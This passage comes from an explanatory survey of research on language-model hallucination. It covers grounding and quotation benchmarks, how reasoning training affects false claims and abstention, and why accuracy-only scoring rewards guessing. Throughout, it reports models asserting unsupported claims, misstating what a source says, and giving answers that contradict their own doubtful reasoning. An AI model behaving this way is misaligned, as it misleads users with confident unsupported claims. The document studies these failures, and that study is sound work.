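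Kwok and colleagues tested this explanation by withholding the logs and replacing the symptom with a vague description. GPT-5 mini then gave no unsupported correct answers, down from 15% of its attempts. Its accuracy also fell from 35% to 10%, so many of its successes had depended on the removed information. An error message that names the faulty column is arguably evidence, so some of the answers that fell below the threshold may have had weak support rather than none.

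The threshold can also be too generous. Evidence recall records which objects an agent inspected, but Kwok and colleagues caution that covering the accepted path does not prove the answer depended on it. In a small experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash, they hid the contents of each object on the path as the agent reached it. This should often have changed a diagnosis that depended on those contents, but only 2 of 17 grounded diagnoses changed. The agent may have found the same information elsewhere or settled on the answer without needing it.

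Accepting only one path is also a problem because an agent can reach the cause by another sensible route. In 7 of the 64 tasks, one of the shortest routes from symptom to cause would fall below the threshold. Kwok and colleagues have not yet compared their scores with database experts' judgements.

### Training on evidence

Kwok and colleagues also used evidence recall to train an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B. The model attempted each task 12 times, and a correct answer earned a larger reward if it had inspected more of the evidence path. After two rounds, the share of its correct answers that were grounded rose from 83.7% to 94.6% on about 500 tasks kept out of training, and its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. Grounding therefore improved without an increase in model size.

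Two training methods that used a fixed set of earlier examples raised the conditional unsupported rate from 16% to around 50% and lowered accuracy. Rewarding evidence works only if the model already investigates properly some of the time. Qwen2.5-14B could identify renamed columns but almost never inspected enough of the path, so there were no grounded attempts to reward. Two rounds of the same training left its rate nearly unchanged.

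### When the material covers only part of the question

People often give a model material that answers only some of what they ask. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot study, tested two models on three-part questions. In one, a person moving to the UK asks whether they must pay the immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. One version of the reference material states that the surcharge is payable and that family members have the same entitlement as the main visa holder. It doesn't state what the payment covers, but a reader could easily conclude that healthcare will be free for the whole family.

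Mohammadi wrote 30 cases of this kind and had each model answer each case five times. The prompt described the model as an advisory assistant and gave it the reference material, but did not tell it to use only that material. A separate run of a language model graded every part of every answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out anything it did not cover, the rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama.

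The drop is so large that inability probably doesn't explain most of the gap-filling. The models could recognise the missing parts and say so when instructed to. The original prompt didn't say whether they could use their own knowledge, and a helpful adviser might reasonably have done so. Mohammadi applied the strict rule for supplied evidence, counting an added claim as unsupported even if it was true. The figures of 71% and 90% therefore describe default behaviour under an ambiguous prompt.

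The instruction worked less well against a subtler error, in which a model makes a claim stronger than the material supports. For example, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "No", and an English score of 6.5 that most programmes require became simply the score needed. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, it found added claims in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers, respectively. Inability is a more plausible explanation here, because the models made these errors despite the instruction. People also find it hard to decide what counts as an added claim. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the verdicts and agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 and the Sonnet judge on 22.

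Both judges found that the newer Claude model filled fewer gaps than Llama, but they disagreed on whether it did better overall. When Mohammadi combined covered and uncovered parts under the original prompt, the Haiku judge marked 54% of Claude's parts and 44% of Llama's as properly handled, while the Sonnet judge marked 30% and 32%. Adding one sentence to the prompt changed the results far more than switching models did.

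### Unsupported facts that a model can use

Models have more trouble noticing that a question lacks necessary information when it includes a detail that seems to fill the gap. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added details to school arithmetic problems and asked for results that the original problems did not give enough information to calculate. When the added detail was that a man named Jones was born in Ohio, a model correctly replied that it could not determine the total in dollars because the problem gave no financial information. When the detail was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 items by $3 and answered $42.

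Neither detail came from the original problem, but only the price made a calculation possible. Madiraju tested four models on 150 items in each condition and counted how often the models flagged the question as unanswerable. The table shows the results when the added detail concerned someone already in the problem.

| Model | Flagged with an unusable detail | Flagged with a usable detail | Difference |
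|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91% | 79% | 12 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67% | 47% | 20 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 74% | 15 points |

Across the whole experiment, which also included details about people not in the problem, all four models flagged questions less often when the detail was usable, by 8 to 30 points. The larger model in each family flagged more questions in both conditions and showed a smaller drop. The largest model had only 26 billion parameters, so these results don't show how leading models behave. It also ran in a compressed form on different software, which makes it harder to attribute its results to size.

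The answer $42 has a good defence. People use "given that" to ask a listener to accept something for the sake of argument, and Madiraju did not tell the models to reject facts introduced in the question. Answering from such a premise is ordinary conditional reasoning. Madiraju accepts this objection and concludes more narrowly that models check for support less often when they have something to calculate with. This tendency matters more when the unsupported figure comes from a search result or another agent than when a user introduces it deliberately.

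Two other results are harder to explain this way. On questions about reading passages, models sometimes claimed that the passage contained the invented premise, which misrepresents the evidence even if accepting the premise was reasonable. Madiraju also put a wrong number partway through worked solutions and had Gemma 4 E2B continue from there. The model reached the correct answer 22.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% when the number was missing. It could have found the error by checking the original problem, but it flagged anything wrong in only 34% of cases.

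Larger models also weren't consistently better at checking worked solutions. When asked whether the answer followed from the solution, Gemma 4 26B rejected 29% of solutions containing an invented fact, compared with 21% for the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B. But it rejected only 5% of solutions with a missing step, compared with 22% for the smaller model. The models weren't told to require every step, so passing a solution that skipped an obvious step may have been reasonable.

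### Quotations that support part of a claim

Asking a model to quote its evidence makes it easier to check whether that evidence supports its claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models the same sections of heart and diabetes guidelines and asked them 222 clinical questions that another model had written from the guidelines. The models had to follow each clinical claim with an exact quotation that supported it. A program first checked whether the quotation appeared in the cited section, and a language model then judged whether the quotation supported every point in the claim.

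For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The passage it quoted supported the dose and the purpose but did not mention when to start. The claim fails under the strict standard because a doctor could not verify that detail from the quotation.

Among claims with at least one accurate quotation, the share that was fully supported ranged from 33.8% for Kimi K3 to 79.0% for GPT-5 mini. The table shows ten of the models. Its last column also counts claims for which a language model found the missing support elsewhere in the supplied sections.

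| Model | Claims with an accurate quotation | Quoted claims with full support | All claims with full support from quotations | All claims, including support found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 79.0% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 76.9% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.5% | 62.4% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 36.2% | 13.2% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 73.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
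| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 60.5% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.5% | 38.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 44.1% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% | 88.4% |

Claude Opus 5 does better than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 when the calculation includes every claim. Haiku is ahead in the second column of percentages only because that column leaves out claims without an accurate quotation, and Haiku had many of those. When every claim is counted, the larger models from each company generally did better, though the small GPT-5 mini narrowly beat the newer GPT-5.4. Differences between companies were larger. GPT-5 mini fully supported more than twice the share of claims that Opus 5 did, although Opus is the larger and newer model. HalluHard, where models cite from memory, also found more consistent differences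 within model families than between them.

Most of the missing support was in sections the models had already received. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1% for Opus 5 and from 33.1% to 88.4% for Kimi K3. The strict scores therefore measure how well a model shows its evidence, and they greatly overstate how often its claims go beyond the sections it received. The eleven models that handled quotations reliably scored between 81.6% and 92.8% after this search, a much narrower range than before.

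The final figures for the smallest models are probably too low, because the search covered only claims that already had a partly supporting quotation. The judge's verdicts on the quotations closely matched those of two human annotators, though both had co-written the study. As in Mohammadi's pilot, instructions made a difference. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues explicitly told them that the quotations had to support every point, but a gap remained.

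### Summaries and long documents

Public leaderboards compare more models on the same task. Vectara, which sells a hallucination detector, gives each model a set of unpublished articles to summarise. Its detector scores every summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The leaderboard reports the percentage of summaries that fail, not how many unsupported claims each one contains. That percentage depends on the detector as well as the model, so a small difference between two models may be due to the detector.

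FACTS Grounding tests longer answers to requests about a supplied document. Automated judges first reject answers that fail to address the request, so a model can't do well by writing very little. They then accept an answer only if the document supports all of it. The overall FACTS score is a simple average of this test and three others (Google DeepMind, 2025). The others cover recall from memory, web search and questions about images.

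The table extends the earlier comparison of two Gemini models to the eight models with the highest overall scores in the December 2025 results from Cheng and colleagues.

| Model | Grounding in a document | Recall from memory | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% |
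| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% |

Across these eight models, the rank correlation between grounding and recall is about 0.12, and between grounding and search about −0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the second-highest grounding score despite the lowest search score and nearly the lowest recall score. These correlations probably understate the true relationship, because a model with a low score on one test could make this list only by doing well on others, which tends to weaken or reverse correlations between the tests. A sample that included much weaker models might show a clearer link to capability.

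By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI leaderboards. This was well above the 69.6% that OpenAI's older GPT-5 scored in December, but only about two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier score, which had a margin of error of two points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the tests of recall and search at that time, with 78.9% and 85.6% respectively.

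## Does training a model to reason at length reduce unsupported claims or add to them?

Training a model to reason at length can reduce unsupported claims or add to them, depending on how developers train it and what a test counts. The most thoroughly trained reasoning models recall more facts correctly than similar models without this training, but less extensive reasoning training often makes recall worse. Reasoning training has also made some models less willing to say that a question has no answer. This effect is not inevitable, since some newer reasoning models decline to answer far more often than those of early 2025.

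### How the training works

Developers start from an ordinary language model and usually train it in two stages. They first train it to imitate long written solutions to many problems. If the solutions come from a stronger reasoning model, developers call this distillation. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model writes several chains of thought for each problem, each ending in an answer. The program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely.

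An unsupported statement may not lower the reward in this kind of training. Suppose a model is asked whether two film directors were born in the same country, and the correct answer is yes because both were born in France. If the model writes in its chain of thought that both were born in Canada and then answers yes, it still gets the full reward, because the program checks only the final answer.

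In one common method, group relative policy optimization, the credit for an attempt depends on how the other attempts at the same question did:

credit = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a credit of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every word in an attempt gets the same credit, so training makes the false statement about Canada more likely. It also makes true statements in wrong attempts less likely. Over many questions these errors should partly cancel, because false steps lead to wrong answers more often than true ones do. But training with this reward doesn't correct a false step that happens to lead to right answers.

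*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) argues that an all-or-nothing reward also causes problems when the model rarely succeeds. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the paper's formula implies that the variance of the training signal is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the square of its average. At a success rate of 1%, this factor is 99, so the signal is almost always zero, with an occasional large jump. The model has to keep trying varied answers, many of them false, to find one that earns a reward. If it always gives the same wrong answer, it gets no signal because it never produces a correct attempt to reinforce. These arguments explain how the training could add false claims, but not how often it does.

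### The dispute of 2025

In early 2025, developers reported conflicting results. DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 scored higher on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, than the model it came from. OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, looked for an explanation in how the models were trained. They grouped released models by whether their developers had used imitation, reinforcement learning or both. They compared each model with a non-reasoning counterpart on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of trivia questions, without giving the models any documents to consult. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with reasoning for ten of the twelve models.

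| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
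| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Imitation only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning improved on both tests. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone lost between 6 and 30 points on TriviaQA. All five models trained by imitation alone had lower averages across the two tests, though Qwen3-14B's fell by only 0.4 points.

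Yao and colleagues did not train these models, so the groups differ in more than the number of stages. Companies use both stages for their flagship models, which may also get better data. The Qwen3-32B comparison uses one model with its reasoning switched on and off, so it tests the effect of reasoning before an answer rather than the effect of the training.

### Repeated mistakes and mismatched answers

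Yao and colleagues describe two ways a chain of thought can go wrong. In one, called flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording the same mistaken idea. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated one supposed quotation until it reached its length limit and never gave a valid answer.

In a think-answer mismatch, a model's final answer departs from its reasoning. For example, a distilled model was asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band. In its chain of thought, it settled on Freddie Keppard but noted that it was not entirely confident. Its final answer instead named Fred Hager, which the reasoning had not supported, and left out the uncertainty.

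A language model searched the wrong answers of three reasoning models for these failures. It found flaw repetition in 15% to 18% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and a mismatch in 4% to 5%. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages of training, the figures were about 6% and 1%. These failures are more common after reinforcement learning alone, but they account for less than a quarter of even DeepMath-Zero's errors. An accuracy score also counts a model that loops without answering as a failure, although it has made no final claim.

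Forgetting is probably not the main reason some models score lower on factual questions after reasoning training. Training changed DeepMath-Zero's parameters far less than GLM-4-Z1-32B's, yet DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA while the GLM model gained almost 3.

Training a model to reason at length may weaken the link between its consistency and its accuracy. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured a model's confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. After the training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but grew from 0.11 to 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.11 to 0.16 for DeepMath-Zero. The last two models had cheaper kinds of training, which made a repeated answer a less reliable sign of a correct one.

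### Li and Ng's results

Li and Ng reached a more pessimistic conclusion from three other tests. TruthfulQA contains questions about popular misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 Chinese questions scored in a similar way. In HaluEval-QA, the model must pick the correct one of two answers to a question. The scores below are percentages of truthful or correct answers.

| Model | Reasoning training | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
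|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | No | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | Yes | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | No | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |

R1 did worse than V3 on all three tests, and the distilled models did far worse than their counterparts. But OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three, so these results do not show that reasoning training always adds false claims.

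The distilled models scored 12% and 15% on HaluEval-QA, where guessing between the two answers would score about 50%. A lack of knowledge cannot explain scores that far below chance. Some models may have run out of space or answered in a format that the marking program did not accept, in which case the scores partly measure how well the models followed the format.

To look for causes, Li and Ng read the answers to 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of the errors came from a wrong step in the reasoning. The next most common problem was a final answer that didn't match sound reasoning, which Yao and colleagues also describe. In other cases R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one.

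### Why the studies disagree

Distilled models did worse in both studies, but the studies disagree about models with the full training, most clearly about DeepSeek-R1. R1 did better than V3 on both of Yao and colleagues' tests and worse on all three of Li and Ng's. Both studies compared the same two models, so the difference must come from the tests or how the researchers ran them.

SimpleQA and TriviaQA test whether a model can retrieve a fact, and a longer search through what it has learned can help. TruthfulQA instead uses questions designed to draw the model into a false belief, and HaluEval-QA presents a plausible wrong answer beside the right one.

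The tests also score abstention differently. Yao and colleagues report only accuracy, so "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer, while TruthfulQA counts a noncommittal reply as truthful. If reasoning training makes a model attempt more questions, its accuracy can rise on SimpleQA while its truthfulness falls on TruthfulQA. Neither study reports how often R1 abstained, so this is only a possible explanation, but OpenAI's results for o3 show the same pattern.

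Those results come from the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the testing and safety document OpenAI published with the models in April 2025. One of its tests, PersonQA, has questions about publicly available facts about people. The last column below assumes that the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, as in OpenAI's other figures.

| PersonQA | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
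| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produced both more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones. On that assumption, o3 gave a definite answer to 29 more questions in every hundred than o1 did, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. o3 was more accurate than o1, but it gave false answers twice as often. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 answered 49% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 51%, compared with 47% and 44% for o1.

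Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result to its size, since smaller models know less. It said that the difference between o1 and o3 needed more research.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) directly measures whether models abstain, using more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, ask about things nobody knows, or come from mathematics and science tests with the necessary information removed.

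One study compared two reasoning models, a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen2.5-based s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions they should have declined to answer, the reasoning models declined 24% less often on average. They were worse at this even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised their accuracy. When a question lacked necessary information, they often supplied it themselves and then calculated an answer from it.

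When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another. The models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but gave definite answers anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but do not report this in their answers. Bronder's experiment with missing table entries also produced confident answers after doubtful chains of thought.

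Both models in the main comparison learned to reason by imitation alone, which also did badly in Yao and colleagues' tests. To study reinforcement learning, Kirichenko and colleagues tested saved versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from before and after a final training stage that rewarded correct answers. The model abstained less often after that stage. Evidence on leading models was weaker. GPT-4o abstained correctly more often on average than o1, but o1 did better on some sets of questions with false premises, and changing o1's reasoning effort had mixed effects.

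A prompt describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without causing many more needless refusals. Part of the problem is therefore how models behave by default, as with the gaps in Mohammadi's reference material. The measurements are approximate because the language model that classified the answers agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

### Rewarding each step

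If the problem is that training ignores the reasoning steps, one remedy is to check them. Li and Ng split each chain of thought into sentences and used a hallucination detector from Vectara to compare each sentence with relevant Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither. The reward for an attempt is the original reward for a correct answer plus the average sentence score.

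The method also gives supported sentences positive credit and contradicted sentences negative credit, regardless of how well the attempt did overall. In the example of the two directors, training would now make the model less likely to state that both were born in Canada, even though its final answer was correct.

Li and Ng trained three small models this way on about 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 ordinary mathematics problems. The table gives the models' scores before and after this training. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

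| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Some of this improvement would have come from any reinforcement learning on the same questions. But Qwen2.5-7B-Base did worse on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA when Li and Ng trained it with the answer reward alone. It also did worse when they added the sentence scores to the reward without adjusting the credit for each sentence. Reinforcement learning can therefore both improve a model's reasoning and reduce its false statements, at least at this size.

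The method penalises false statements much more than unsupported ones. A sentence that the Wikipedia passages neither support nor contradict scores 0 and keeps the credit given to the whole attempt. Li and Ng chose this rule so that harmless phrases such as "Wait" would not count against the model, but it also applies to invented details that the passages do not mention. Such a detail slightly lowers the average sentence score, but training still makes it more likely if the attempt does well overall.

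### Results for newer models

OpenAI still trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the process in almost the same words as the o3 card. But results have changed a great deal since early 2025. OpenAI named gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and claimed significant advances in reducing hallucinations. The clearest sign of change is in the SimpleQA figures given earlier, where o4-mini almost never abstained and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half the questions. Both are reasoning models, so training a model to reason does not prevent it from learning to abstain.

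Later versions have not improved steadily. Aigazine reported these rates for three successive models in OpenAI's tests on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The 5.8% rate for GPT-5.2 was measured with web browsing. Without browsing, the rate was 10.9%, according to CCStartup (2026). Both are far below the model's rate on HalluHard, a test designed to be harder.

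OpenAI has also reported large reductions in hallucinations outside its Thinking line. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that the company found 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims from GPT-5.5 Instant than from GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance. Inaccurate claims fell by 37.3% on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. These are relative reductions, so they don't measure how many false claims remain.

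*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's results on factual questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model said it was unsure on 55.2% of the questions and answered 12.1% incorrectly, which leaves about a third correct. It also rejected false premises 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

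CCStartup reports that Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7 rejected false premises 77.2% of the time. On two tests of hallucinations about the model's input, Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos on one (89.5% to 84.8%) and lower on the other (91.8% to 93.8%).

The companies ran these tests themselves, and the figures compare finished products that differ in many ways besides reasoning. The figures show that a reasoning model can have a low rate of false claims, but not how much the reasoning training contributed.

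### Longer reasoning with the same plan

Reasoning models also differ in how much they write before answering, and HalluHard reported mixed results from varying reasoning effort. The effect of length is hard to isolate because a model tends to write more on questions it has trouble answering. For one version of Qwen3-4B, longer chains of thought were associated with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.25).

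Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed most of this effect. They had each of 25 models solve the same problem many times, then paired a shorter chain of thought with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. After a program hid the numbers, a language model confirmed that the plans matched. They measured the effect of length as the accuracy of the longer chains minus the accuracy of the shorter ones.

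On MATH-500, the difference was −0.5 percentage points for 13 independently trained reasoning models, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 0. It was +1.9 points for five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and +0.4 for five models without reasoning training, which could be chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the check on the plans, the difference rose to +3.2 points for the distilled models and changed to −2.4 for the models without reasoning training, but stayed close to zero, at −0.7, for the independently trained reasoning models.

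Wang and Reid also labelled the function of the extra text. Checking a result distinguished the longer chains that succeeded from those that failed, most clearly in the distilled models, while restating or elaborating on a step did not. In a separate experiment, they padded short chains with fluent text that contained no reasoning, which gave almost none of the benefit of extra reasoning steps.

Wang and Reid's result is compatible with the gains that s1.1 made from a larger token limit. They compared different ways of carrying out the same plan, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues cut the model off at the limit, possibly before it had finished its plan. Wang and Reid's result is also little evidence about whether reasoning training itself helps, since that training may teach a model to choose better plans.

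The findings on checking may not carry over to factual claims. A model can test a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but without a document or a search, it can only check a half-remembered birthplace against the same memory. In a further test on questions that need everyday knowledge, more verbose reasoning lowered accuracy for two of four model families.

Wang and Reid also measured only whether the final answer was correct. A longer chain of thought could therefore contain more unsupported statements without changing their result, just as it can contain them and still receive the full reward in training.

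## Why can a model know more and still guess as often?

A model that knows more has fewer questions it can't answer, but whether it guesses on those depends largely on how developers train and score it. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that guesses whenever it lacks the answer has a hallucination rate of 100% by Artificial Analysis's formula, whether it knows 40% of the answers or 90%.

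The best-known explanation is in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, which published an earlier version in September 2025. Part of the argument is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and the rest is about how developers score models.

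### Why pretraining produces errors

To produce only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise with an imaginary quiz. They divide all the plausible statements on a subject into a valid set *V* and an error set *E*. Half of the quiz items come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are random picks from *E*. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can take the quiz. If the probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Then:

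error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a statement the model produces is an error.
- The quiz error rate is the share of quiz items that the model classifies wrongly.
- δ is a calibration gap. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold with the share of the training text that those statements make up.

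The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. An error that the model classifies as valid has a weight of only 1/(2|*E*|) in the quiz, but the model produces it with probability greater than 1/|*E*|, more than twice that weight. If the model classifies valid statements as errors, it gives each of them very little probability, at most |*V*|/|*E*| in total. When δ is small, the rest of the probability below the threshold has to go to errors.

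Suppose the training text contains nothing about someone's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. Its only mistake is the true date, but that date makes up half the quiz, so the quiz error rate is 1/2. Since δ is 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the chance that a random date is wrong.

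A larger model would do no better at guessing facts that follow no pattern. OpenAI compares this to labeling pet photos. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photo.

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because the training text usually gives a date and the model never does. Pretraining keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can move the model away from the training text and towards saying "I don't know".

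### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that state a fact found in no other example, and |*E*| is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. If *s* is 20% for a billion examples about birthdays, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point. A model with no calibration gap would give a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time. The bound is close to the best possible, since some calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about *s*.

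The share of one-off facts in the training text estimates how much that text left out, though those facts are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday examples are one-offs, about a fifth of the questions drawn from the same source will be about birthdays the model has never seen. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

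Some errors don't fit this pattern. Books and papers tend to be mentioned in many places, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Other errors come from a model that is badly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably, according to OpenAI. More capability removes errors like this one, but it can remove errors about arbitrary facts only if the model has seen the facts.

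### Why a guess pays

Suppose a model is 20% confident in an answer. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing still earns more on average at 1% confidence, so abstaining is never the best choice.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and the model's confidence is *c*, a guess earns on average:

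*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for *t* = 0.75 it is 3. (The 2025 version of the paper gives 2 for the second penalty, which is a slip.)

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

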